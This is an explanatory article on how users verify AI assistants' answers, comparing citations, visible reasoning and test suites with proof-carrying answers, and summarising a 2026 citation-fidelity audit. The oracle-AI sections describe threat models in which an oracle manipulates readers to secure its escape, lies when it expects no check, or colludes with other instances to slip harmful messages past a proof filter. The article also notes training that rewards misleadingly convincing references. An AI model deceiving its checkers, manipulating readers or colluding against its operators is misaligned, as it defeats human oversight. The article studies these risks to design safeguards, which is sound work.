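# How users can check an AI assistant's answers: citations, visible reasoning and tests compared with proof-carrying answers

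## What an assistant shows beside its answer, and what it means to check one

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model offered to the public that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Assistants make mistakes in fluent prose, so a reader often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one by looking at it. Their developers now accompany answers with links to sources, a display of the model's reasoning, or the results of tests on code. A *support* is anything that comes with an answer so that someone can check it. The *checker* is the person or program that examines the support and accepts or rejects the answer.

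Earlier proposals for oracle AI, a system that is allowed to affect the world only by answering questions, aimed at a stricter standard, the *proof-carrying answer*. Such an answer comes with a proof that a small, trusted program can check without trusting the system that gave the answer. The program has to be sound, meaning that it does not accept a false claim whatever the answering system does.

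### Where answers and their supports come from

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. No step in this loop checks whether the answer is true, so the same procedure produces both true and false sentences.

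In retrieval, a search program fetches outside documents that match the question, and software adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The answer can then include links to those documents. The model still writes by predicting text, so a link beside a sentence does not guarantee that the sentence matches the document.

In *WebGPT*, an early system of this kind from OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave the GPT-3 model a text-only browser and a few commands, which let it search Bing, follow links, scroll, find a phrase on a page and quote a passage. Each time the model quoted, the software stored the page title, domain name and extract. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the stored extracts and wrote an answer with numbered references. The references were primarily meant to help with training, in which paid raters compared about 21,500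 pairs of answers. Without references, the raters would have had to research every claim themselves. The references also let ordinary users follow the sources.

The next year a DeepMind team built GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe as a model that gives an exact quotation with each answer. Their software forwarded the question to Google Search and showed the model the resulting pages. The model then wrote the answer and the quotation as one string, and while it was quoting, the software could restrict it to word sequences that really occurred in the retrieved page. This kept the model from inventing a quotation. It could still choose a poor one. The order of writing matters here as well, because the probability of the whole string splits into two factors:

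P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

The model first writes an answer with the documents in its input, then writes a quoted passage to go with it. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the passage was the reason for the answer.

Both systems were research prototypes, and products followed within a few years. Microsoft announced on 7 February 2023 that it was integrating ChatGPT into Bing, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) announced web search inside ChatGPT on 31 October 2024 for paying subscribers, with links in the conversation and a button that opens a sidebar of sources. By February 2025 people could use it without an account. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined nine assistants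 as they stood in July 2025. All nine placed references within the text of the answer, six also used a sidebar, and five used a footer. Seven showed a preview when the user held the cursor over a reference, so the user could see part of the page without opening it.

Assistants began to show their reasoning later. A *chain of thought* is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. Since every new token depends on the tokens before it, the written steps can change the answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to produce such chains by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI showed users a model-generated summary instead of the raw chain. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the hope of monitoring the chain for signs of manipulation. To make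 that monitoring possible, the company wanted the chain free of any training to please users or comply with policy, and it did not want to show the public the unpolished result. *Visible reasoning*, the step-by-step text that a user sees, may therefore be the chain itself or a second text about it.

Code allows a third support because a computer can run it. The model writes a program the same way it writes prose, but software around the model can execute the commands it writes and add the output to its input. A *test* runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one; a *test suite* is a set of such tests. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented an assistant that edits code and runs tests in an isolated copy of the user's files. OpenAI had trained it to repeat the tests until they pass. At the end, the user receives the changed code with citations to terminal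 logs and test outputs. In an addendum to the system card (its safety document for the underlying models), OpenAI described these citations as evidence the user can use to validate the work. OpenAI still told users in the launch announcement to review all generated code by hand before running it or merging it into their own.

### Checking and being persuaded

A nurse might ask an assistant for the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen for injection (called paracetamol in Britain) for an adult who weighs 44 kg, and for a small function that computes the maximum from body weight. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for this product, in the January 2021 version, gives a maximum of 4,000 mg in 24 hours for adults and adolescents who weigh at least 50 kg. Below 50 kg, the maximum is 75 mg per kilogram in 24 hours, or 3,300 mg for this patient. Both limits include acetaminophen from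 all routes and all products.

Suppose the assistant replies that the maximum is 4,000 mg, adds that the limit exists to protect the liver, and links to a national health service. The true remark about the liver and the reputable-looking link may well convince the nurse, but neither helps her tell whether the maximum is 4,000 mg or 3,300 mg. If she stops there, she has not checked the answer. Nakano and colleagues saw this risk in their own system, whose answers looked more authoritative partly because they included citations.

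*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification as determining whether a candidate answer is correct, and separates it from explanations that only describe how a system decided. The paper gives the example of a program that reports a route through a maze from entrance to exit. If the program reports only that a route exists, a person must solve the maze or trust the program. If it highlights a path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the words that most influenced a program's verdict on the tone of a review doesn't allow this kind of check, because a reader can find the highlighted words sensible and still be unable to establish that the verdict is right.

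A user who examines the support for an answer may still not find out whether the answer is right. The nurse's link could lead to NHS 111 Wales' *Paracetamol for adults*, a page for people who take the drug at home. It says adults can take two 500 mg tablets four times in 24 hours, which comes to 4,000 mg, so the source backs the figure for adults in general. But the answer is wrong for her patient. The same page tells people under 50 kg to check their maximum dose with a doctor or pharmacist, and her question was about an injection.

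Early builders of systems that cite sources knowingly asked raters to judge whether an answer was supported rather than whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues argued that it is much easier to judge whether a set of sources backs a claim than whether the claim is true, and easier to write a procedure that different raters will apply the same way. They also warned that training a model on such judgments rewards it for picking references that raters will find convincing, even where these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Menick and colleagues asked their raters whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They acknowledged that an answer can meet both criteria and be false.

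An answer can also be correct when its support fails a check. A dead link under the figure of 3,300 mg would fail, but the figure would still be correct. Likewise, in Fok and Weld's maze, a highlighted path that runs through a wall is invalid, but another route may still exist.

### Four questions to ask of any support

A passed check usually establishes less than the user wanted to know, and much of the difference between supports is in how much less. To see what a check established, it helps to write the result as a full sentence, such as "this page contains this figure" or "the function returned the expected value for these three weights".

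The kinds of evidence differ in who produced them. An outside author wrote the cited page, but the assistant chose to cite it. Visible reasoning comes from the model itself or from a model that summarises the reasoning. Tests may come from the user, from colleagues who worked on the code earlier, or from the assistant. When one system supplies both the answer and the evidence, the same misunderstanding can affect both. For example, an assistant that wrongly takes 4,000 mg as the limit at every adult weight will write a function that applies that limit and a test that expects 4,000 at 44 kg, so the test will pass despite the error.

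Checks differ in how much time, effort and prior knowledge they require. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) treats these requirements as a property of the particular claim, so they can differ widely even between two claims about the same logic puzzle. One clue may be enough to rule out that the Dane owns the dog, or the solver may have to combine several. A reader can catch a wrong common fact by looking it up, and a wrong solution to a system of equations by substituting the numbers into one equation, but an answer to an open question can't be checked at all.

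Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Fok and Weld give the example of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take an exponential search, while checking a finished one takes a single pass over the links. Long arguments in prose are rarely so easy to check. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, lists what the checker of a scientific paper has to do: identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, see whether the evidence bears on the claim, judge the methods, and keep track of the limitations. Every reader who wants to verify the paper has to repeat this work. Ma writes about science, but the same holds for an assistant's long answer, though often only one person will ever read it.

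Either a program or a person can check an answer. A program applies the same rule every time, but somebody must first state the rule exactly. A person can notice that a page about tablets is the wrong source for an answer about an injection. But a person can also skip the check, so leaving checking to users works only if they do it.

### The dose request with each support

The table applies the four questions to the nurse's request. The citation and the reasoning are about the dose, and the tests and the proof are about the function.

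| Support | What a passed check establishes | Who produced the evidence | What the check costs | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation to the FDA label | The label gives this limit for this weight group | The label's authors; the assistant chose the source | Opening the label, finding the right row, one multiplication | The nurse |
| Visible reasoning | The displayed steps follow from one another | The model, or a model that summarises its reasoning | Reading each step and redoing the arithmetic | The nurse |
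| Test suite | The function gave the expected results for the tested weights | The assistant or the user wrote the tests; running them produced the results | Little computing time, plus reading the tests | A program runs the tests; a person judges the expected values |
| Proof | The function meets a formal statement for every weight | Anyone, the assistant included | Little computing time, plus reading the statement | A program checks the proof; a person judges the statement |

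A useful citation would lead the nurse to the label's dosing table for adults and adolescents. She finds the row for patients under 50 kg, reads 75 mg per kilogram and multiplies by the patient's weight, 44 kg. She still has to find out whether a later version has replaced the label, and whether her patient has already taken the drug in another product.

The reasoning display might read: "The patient is an adult under 50 kg. The label allows 15 mg per kilogram every six hours. Four doses fit into a day, which makes 60 mg per kilogram. The maximum is therefore 2,640 mg." The first two statements are true and the arithmetic is correct, so a nurse who redoes the sums will find no mistake. But the label's daily maximum is 75 mg per kilogram, which matches its other schedule of 12.5 mg per kilogram every four hours. The mistake is the assumption that one permitted schedule sets the daily limit,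 and the nurse needs the label to catch it. She also can't tell from the display whether the model arrived at 2,640 mg this way.

For the second half of the request the assistant might write this function, meant for patients of 13 and over:

```python
def max_daily_mg(weight_kg):
    if weight_kg >= 50:
        return 4000
    return 75 * weight_kg
```

A small test suite could run the function at 44 kg, 50 kg and 70 kg and check that it returns 3,300, 4,000 and 4,000. If the assistant had typed "greater than" where the label requires "greater than or equal to", the function would return 3,750 for a patient of exactly 50 kg, and only the 50 kg test would catch the error.

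A proof would cover every weight. The formal statement could be: for every weight *w* above zero, the function returns 4,000 if *w* is at least 50, and 75 × *w* if *w* is below 50. A proof checker, a program that compares each step of a proof with fixed rules of logic, accepts or rejects the argument regardless of whether a mathematician or the assistant wrote it. But someone copied the numbers 50, 75 and 4,000 from the label into the statement, and a statement with the wrong numbers could have an equally valid proof. The proof also doesn't cover units. If a colleague enters the patient's weight in pounds, 97 instead of 44, the function returns 4,000 mg, as the theorem requires.

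## What oracle AI proposals asked for: answers that carry their own proof

Most proposals for oracle AI did not call for proofs. Among the best-known texts from 2010 to 2017, only two require an answer to pass a program's check before it is released. Both are 2010 forum posts by Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI alignment researcher: *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* and *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, recommends asking questions with checkable answers as one way to use an oracle that may be lying. The other proposals relied on isolation, short lists of permitted answers, or rewards that leave the system nothing to gain from misleading anyone. The idea of supplying a product with its own proof is older and comes from software security, where Necula (1997) developed it for programs in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

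### Controls other than proof

An oracle that can only answer questions still affects the people who read its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) models this with a deliberately pessimistic case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns the highest possible reward by escaping, and can give at least one answer that would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises reward will give that answer, whatever the question was. Building an oracle without goals may not be possible. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book, quotes an old reply from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a system able to produce superhuman answers already needs goals to decide what to learn and how to search.

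Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, discuss many ways to control an oracle, such as physically isolating it and resetting it between questions. They conclude that an oracle may be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still dangerous. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposes a confinement protocol meant to delay the harm a superintelligent system might do. It limits people to "safe questions", which a human could have answered without the system. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each needing about three years of work, and no reason to prefer either, so she asks which to try first. The answer takes one bit, and a wrong answer delays the cure by about three years. She acts on the answer without checking it, and the protocol protects her by limiting the harm a bad answer can do.

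Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, argued for "tool AI", a system that works like Google Maps. It calculates which action best serves a stated aim, then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. The user decides what to do. Karnofsky wanted an explanation that a person can follow, but he did not ask for one that would expose every false recommendation.

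Armstrong and O'Rourke change what the oracle can earn. In their *counterfactual oracle*, software normally switches the system off, with no reward, before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally and at random, it hides the answer from everyone instead, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Let *F* be the quantity in question, say a share price in three months, and *o* the oracle's answer. Let *I* be 1 when the software hides the answer and 0 when people read it. One suitable reward is:

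R = −I × (F − o)²

Cases in which people read the answer contribute nothing, so the oracle has no reason to influence readers. In the hidden cases the expected reward splits into two parts:

−Var(F | hidden) − (E[F | hidden] − o)²

The first part measures how uncertain the outcome is, and an unread answer cannot change it. The second part is zero when *o* equals the expected value of *F* and negative otherwise, so the oracle does best by giving an honest forecast.

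This design needs questions that a program can score later, but the program scores only the answers that nobody sees. The user reads an unchecked forecast and relies on the incentives behind it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the software hides the answer.

The forecast also describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but stayed above zero when people saw them. Their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only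 from a list of answers that its operators believe are safe.

### Proposals that did call for verification

*Superintelligence 15* summarises Bostrom's claim, in chapter 10, that an oracle may be useful even if its goals differ from its users', because some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. For example, a mathematician can ask for a proof of a proposition and check it with a simple mechanical procedure. When verifying answers takes a lot of work, Bostrom suggests checking a random sample. If 5% of an oracle's answers were wrong, a random sample of 60 would miss every error only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). But Bostrom warns that an oracle could answer truthfully when it expects people can check and lie otherwise, so a sample with no errors is no evidence about answers that nobody can verify.

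*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes letting operators see an AI's answer only if a program has verified it. Christiano wanted to run a dangerous AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while the program and its output stay unreadable. The AI would have to design a second AI whose good behaviour a program could confirm automatically. The checking program would examine the encrypted design, and the operators would decrypt one bit showing whether it passed. If it failed, they would see nothing else. Christiano adds that the same box would work for any problem with a unique answer that a program can verify.

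The *Oracle* entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, lists a narrower system called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, which would report only that a theorem has a proof in set theory. Other authors want proofs about systems that act. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that AI write software together with proofs that it meets formal specifications, and that hardware run only software that has such a proof. In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson (2021) proposes that one generation of advanced AI use proofs of this kind in its dealings with the next.

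### How proof-carrying code works

Necula wanted a host computer to be able to run a program from an unknown source at full speed without risking damage, a common problem in computing. One of his cases was the packet filter, a small program that an application installs in the core of an operating system to select which network packets it receives. A faulty or hostile filter could overwrite memory anywhere on the machine.

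1. The host publishes a safety policy. For a packet filter, the policy allows reads from the packet and from a small scratch area, and writes to the scratch area only. It also states what the filter may assume, for example that every packet is at least 64 bytes long.
2. The producer writes the filter and derives from it a *verification condition*, a logical formula that holds only if every instruction obeys the policy. If the filter reads four bytes starting at position 12, the formula includes the clause "for every packet length *n*, if *n* ≥ 64 then 12 + 4 ≤ *n*".
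3. The producer proves the formula by any method, including a large automatic prover that nobody else trusts, and sends the code and the proof together.
4. The host derives the formula again from the code it has received. It does not accept the producer's copy. A small checker then confirms that the proof proves exactly this formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the host runs the filter and does not need to monitor each memory access.

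If an attacker changes position 12 to position 2,000 in transit, the host derives a clause that requires 2,004 ≤ *n* for every packet of 64 bytes or more. This clause is false, so neither the old proof nor any other can prove it. If a change leaves the code safe and the proof valid, the host accepts the code without harm. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or why.

The host still has to trust the policy, the program that derives the formula, and the checker. The proof also covers only what the policy specifies, so a filter can respect every memory limit but select the wrong packets.

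### Soundness, completeness and proof by questioning

Soundness has a counterpart, completeness. A checker is *complete* if an honest and able prover, the party that supplies the proof, can get it to accept every true claim of the kind it handles. Some checkers make random choices, so the exact definitions of both properties use probabilities:

- Completeness: for every true claim *x*, the checker accepts with probability at least *c* when it deals with the honest prover.
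- Soundness: for every false claim *x* and every prover, the checker accepts with probability at most *s*.

A good checker has *c* close to 1 and *s* close to 0. Soundness covers every prover, including one with access to the checker's code and unlimited time to look for weaknesses, while completeness covers only the honest prover. A checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless. Neither property prevents a prover from withholding a proof.

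A written proof is a fixed text that the checker reads. In an *interactive proof*, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) introduced in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the checker asks the prover questions that the prover cannot predict. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives a standard example. A powerful prover claims that two networks of numbered points have different structures, so that no renumbering turns one into the other. The checker can test this claim without comparing the structures itself. It secretly picks one network, shuffles its numbers, and asks the prover which network it started from. A strong enough prover can always tell if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, because the shuffled network could then have come from either one. The chance that a prover making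 a false claim guesses correctly in all of 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies this to machine learning. Developers usually report a model's accuracy as an average over many inputs, but a user cannot tell from an average whether a particular answer is right. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then proves to a fixed checker that the answer is correct. Amit and colleagues measure how often the model does both on typical inputs. The checker's soundness, by contrast, holds for every input and every model, including badly trained or malicious ones.

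The test problem was finding the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6. It also supplies two whole numbers as proof, here −1 and 3, and the checker confirms that 6 divides both inputs and that (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6. No wrong answer can pass this check. An answer of 12 fails because 12 does not divide 30. An answer of 3 fails because any sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6, so no pair of whole numbers produces 3. A model that often fails to find the two numbers is less useful, but any answer the checker accepts is still correct.

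Amit and colleagues train such models on records of successful exchanges with the checker, or by rewarding the model when the checker accepts. Related work trains models to convince weaker checkers, or has models debate each other, to handle answers that are too long or hard for people to review.

### The argument for using an answer from a source one does not trust

These proposals share an argument, though few of them set it out in full. It has four premises:

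1. Checking an answer costs much less than finding it.
2. The checker is sound whatever the prover is trying to achieve.
3. The user can state exactly what a correct answer must satisfy.
4. Receiving the output does no harm in itself.

If all four hold, a person can use answers from a system far more capable than any human, even if the system is hostile, without knowing how its developers trained it.

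### Is checking really cheaper?

Checking a formal proof takes far less time than finding one by blind search. A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* worked out that checking time grows in proportion to the proof's length *n*, while a blind search would have to go through 2ⁿ binary texts of that length. For a proof of 100 binary digits, that is about 10³⁰ candidates.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to find it depends on the exact claim. Confirming that a text proves a theorem takes little work, but confirming that it is the *shortest* proof may require trying every shorter text. Similarly, in Fok and Weld's three-colour problem, a finished colouring is quick to check, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that no colouring exists.

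Interaction helps with some of these cases. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that a fast checker, by asking a prover random questions, can verify any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation took. One such claim is that a network has no three-colouring. However, the prover may need astronomical computing power, and the claim must still be mathematical. Bostrom's random sampling is better suited to questions about medicine or history, but it works only where people can check the sampled answers.

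### Can a clever prover fool the checker?

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that no filter could be safe, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some inputs will make the filter misbehave. Others replied that the commenter was confusing finding a proof with checking one. The theorem shows that in any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. A proof checker never has to settle such a statement, because it only tests the steps of the proof it receives. The theorem therefore limits which truths a prover can establish, but it doesn't help a liar get a falsehood accepted.

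Programming errors in the checker are a more practical worry. Another participant in the discussion estimated that even very good software has about one error in 10,000 lines, after first recalling a rate a hundred times lower. At one error in 10,000 lines, a 500-line checker would contain 0.05 errors on average. Most errors would not let a false proof through, but a hostile prover would look for those that do. A short checker gives the prover less code to search, and users can run a proof through several checkers written by different people. Users still have to trust the rules of logic. One participant was "OK risking the universe" on the consistency of ordinary arithmetic, and few mathematicians would consider that assumption the weak point.

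### Can the user state the question exactly?

A commenter on Christiano's first post doubted that anyone could verify that a finished AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence would behave well. The commenter had in mind proof methods meant for trusted programmers, who would use them to preserve a system's good intentions as it modifies itself. A reply argued that the superintelligence could find the proof, however difficult, as long as people had a formal language for stating what they wanted, but conceded that writing this statement might be as hard as the original problem. This concession matters more than the dispute about methods, because people can't trust the prover to decide what should be proved and must do that themselves.

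Christiano's second post illustrates the same difficulty with a cure for cancer. Perhaps almost every treatment that meets the stated conditions also kills the patient, or everyone else. A checker would then correctly accept a disastrous answer, even from a prover that wasn't hostile.

One response is to ask smaller questions about things with exact definitions, such as memory safety or the greatest common divisor, though the answers are then less useful. According to Arbital, people might safely learn from a provability oracle that a theorem has a proof, but nobody can see how to use this ability "to save the world". Ordinary users have more modest goals, yet they too can face a *specification gap* between the statement that a program checked and what they wanted to know or have, as the evidence on machine-checked proofs shows.

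### Can a correct answer do harm?

Christiano considered a filter that blocks everything except valid solutions, but rejected it because a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, could also contain an encoded threat. The filter guarantees that the proof is correct, but the system can still choose among many correct proofs and pick one for its effect on the people who read it.

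He therefore reduced the output to one bit. The system gives its proof to a filter, which reports after exactly ten minutes only whether the proof was valid or not. The operators use a new system for each request. They ask for a proof one digit long, then two digits, and so on until the filter reports a valid proof. They then ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0 and, if none arrives, for one that begins with 1, and continue this way until they have every digit. This gives them the shortest proof the systems could find or, if several have that length, the first in numerical order. Because the filter checks every proof, a system can't fake success. It can only withhold a proof, and the operators destroy any system that doesn't supply one.

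Commenters pointed out that the systems might cooperate without communicating, by each predicting what the others would do. They could all withhold every proof except those carrying a harmful message. The search would then pass over short, harmless proofs and stop at a longer, harmful one. The proof checker would correctly accept it as valid, so the flaw was in the systems' incentives. Christiano at first answered that a system that cares most about its own survival gains nothing from such a sacrifice, but he later added to the post: "This scheme doesn't work at all."

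Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar danger in their low-bandwidth design. Suppose operators consider any message of up to five bits safe and want an answer of ten bits. If they get half from each of two oracles, the combined answer may be dangerous even if each half is harmless. The danger goes away if the operators can verify the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they start the second oracle.

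Proof-carrying code almost entirely avoids this problem because the host checks the proof by machine and no person needs to read it. An assistant's user reads the answer and often its support as well, and any sentence in them can influence her, including those that no check covers. In a reply about a drug dose, the realistic risk is that a true remark about the liver could make a wrong maximum dose more believable, rather than a hidden threat, which few people expect.

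### The standard for an assistant's supports

Soundness matters even when an assistant is not trying to deceive anyone, because training can still lead it to produce misleading support for its answers. Nakano and colleagues warned, for example, about references picked to convince raters. Christiano's genie would select misleading evidence on purpose, but a reader who accepts an answer because it is convincing can be misled in either case.

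Users can judge a citation, a display of reasoning or a test suite by asking whether it could still have passed if the claim were false and someone had picked it to get the claim accepted. The answer depends on how much the claim covers. A nurse who opens the drug label on the regulator's own site and finds 75 mg per kilogram has a nearly sound check that the label gives this figure, because the assistant cannot alter the page. She cannot tell from the label alone whether 3,300 mg is safe for her patient today, which is a wider claim.

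## Source citations: whether the cited page supports the claim

The nurse had one figure to look up and an official label to find it in. Most links in an assistant's answer lead to longer and less authoritative pages, which the assistant picked from many candidates. Such a citation can fail the reader in five ways:

- The page does not exist. Either the model made up the address, or the owner has removed the page.
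- The page exists but does not contain the claim. *Citation fidelity* is whether the cited page says what the answer attributes to it.
- The page contains the claim but is an unsuitable source for it, as when a supplement seller's blog stands behind a maximum dose.
- The page is wrong.
- The model did not draw on the page. It wrote the sentence from its training or from some other page, and added the link afterwards.

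A citation can fail in any one respect and still pass in the others. Users can open the link to see whether the page exists, and read it to see whether it contains the claim. Judging whether the source is suitable takes some knowledge of the field, and checking whether it is right takes other evidence. Users can't tell from the screen whether the model used the source to produce its answer.

### Citation precision and recall

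*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced two measures of support that later audits still use. People checked each statement in answers from four early products (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) against the pages cited for it.

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

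If several pages each support part of a statement, and only together support all of it, each of them counts towards precision.

Suppose an answer about acetaminophen makes three statements that need support. The first gives the limit of 75 mg per kilogram and cites the label, which supports it. The second says the limit covers all products that contain the drug and cites the label and two other pages, but only the label supports it. The third is about liver damage and has no citation. Recall is 2 out of 3 because two of the three statements are supported, and precision is 2 out of 4 because two of the four citations support their statements. An assistant can raise its precision by citing less, but this lowers its recall, so neither number is very informative alone.

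Across the four products, citation recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. This means that citations fully supported about half of the statements, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Neither measure covers whether the cited page is correct, so an answer in which every sentence accurately cited a hoax would score 100% on both.

### What CiteTrace measured

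Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, ran a much larger audit in March and April 2026. They took 400 question titles from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, public question-and-answer sites on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and bicycle repair. They chose communities where answering takes expertise and where companies have an interest in the answer. They put the 11,200 questions to ten models from five providers, with web search on and no instructions about how to cite. A program then fetched the cited pages. The resulting dataset, CiteTrace, contains 761,495 pairs of an answer passage and the text of a page cited for it.

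A language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, read each pair and gave it one of five grades for fidelity:

| Grade | Relation of the passage to the page | Share | Counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the main claim | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | The passage drops a qualifier or widens the claim | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed | The page has related content, but not this claim in this context | 6.1% | Yes |
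| Fabricated | The main claim is nowhere on the page | 24.5% | Yes |

The two grades that count as failures add up to 30.6%. This total excludes "contradicted", which is odd because a page that argues the opposite is worse support than a page on another subject. The stated reason is that a reader can at least find the claim on the page in some form. Including "contradicted" would raise the failure rate only to 31.7%, while counting every citation not graded "supported" would raise it to 38.8%.

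CiteTrace includes only claims that have a linked citation, so it measures something close to precision but nothing comparable to recall. It found no fidelity failure in 69.4% of citations. This figure and the 74.5% precision from 2023 do not show a trend, because the questions, judges and definitions all differ.

The audit also graded whether each source was suitable. The judge assigned the page to one of ten subjects and one of six types of publisher, and a fixed grid gave each combination a score from 1 to 5. A forum scores 5 on programming, where sites such as Stack Overflow are authoritative, and 1 on medicine. Panels of ten specialists per subject had rated the grid's cells, and every score differed from their consensus by less than two points. The audit found that 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources, meaning a score of 1 or 2. The share was 38.3% for medical, legal and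 financial pages and 21.1% for the rest. The score doesn't depend on the quality of the individual page, so an excellent blog post by a pharmacologist fails while a careless government page passes.

A third check compared the page's purpose with the question's, to catch cases such as an advertisement cited for a factual question. Only 5.1% of citations failed it.

### Good sources or accurate use of them

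The models that did best on fidelity tended to do badly on suitability, and vice versa. The table lists all ten models in order of fidelity. Its last two columns, discussed later, cover whole answers.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Unsuitable sources | Mean citations per answer | Answers with no fidelity failure, if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 5.3 | 50% | 64% |
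| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 12.7 | 17% | 37% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 6.8 | 26% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 7.2 | 8% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.7 | 1% | 12% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 11.4 | 1% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 8.8 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 5.8 | 4% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 9.0 | 1% | 8% |
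| GPT-5 mini | 44.8% | 14.2% | 6.4 | 2% | 14% |

GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and 5.3% from blogs and social media. For Claude Haiku, the shares were 12.8% and 31.8%. When asked why people should not exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku repeated a passage from a fitness app's blog almost word for word, so the cited page supported the claim but was a poor source. When asked about the severity of Covid-19, GPT-5 cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for a sentence that the CDC page does not contain.

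Seo and colleagues think each provider's search system is the main cause, because models from the same provider resemble each other. Differences between providers account for 88% of the variation in fidelity and 96% of the variation in suitability, but the study compares only five providers. The trade-off is also not strict. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had a fidelity failure rate 16 percentage points lower than plain Sonar's, while its share of unsuitable sources was only 1.5 points higher. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both measures. A provider could presumably improve one without worsening the other, although none of the ten models did well on both.

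### How far to trust the 30.6%

On a sample of 200 citations, the judge's fidelity grades agreed well with the majority verdict of three people. Cohen's kappa was 0.858, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A bigger problem is how to interpret the grades. The CDC page that GPT-5 cited gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% did not die, which follows from those two numbers, and added that death alone is too narrow a standard for a significant illness. The judge graded the citation as fabricated because neither the percentage nor the comment is on the page. By the same standard, a link to the drug label would fail as support for 3,300 mg, since the label gives only 75 mg per kilogram, which the reader must multiply by body weight.

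Other citations graded "fabricated" would not help a reader check the claim. Grok cited a tutorial for details of an image-recognition network that are correct but come from the original research paper and do not appear in the tutorial. The grade means that the judge did not find the claim on the cited page. The page is real, and the claim may still be true.

Differences in how the researchers selected passages also weaken the comparison between providers. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took two sentences around each link as the passage that the page should support. For Anthropic and Google, they used passages that the providers' software returned in a separate field. A two-sentence window can include a neighbouring sentence that the link was never meant to cover, which would raise the failure rate. Anthropic's failure rate may instead be too low. The published Claude Haiku passage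 is so close to the fitness blog's wording that the field may have held an excerpt from the page instead of the assistant's own sentence. If that happened often, Anthropic's rate is low partly because the researchers were comparing pages with excerpts from those same pages.

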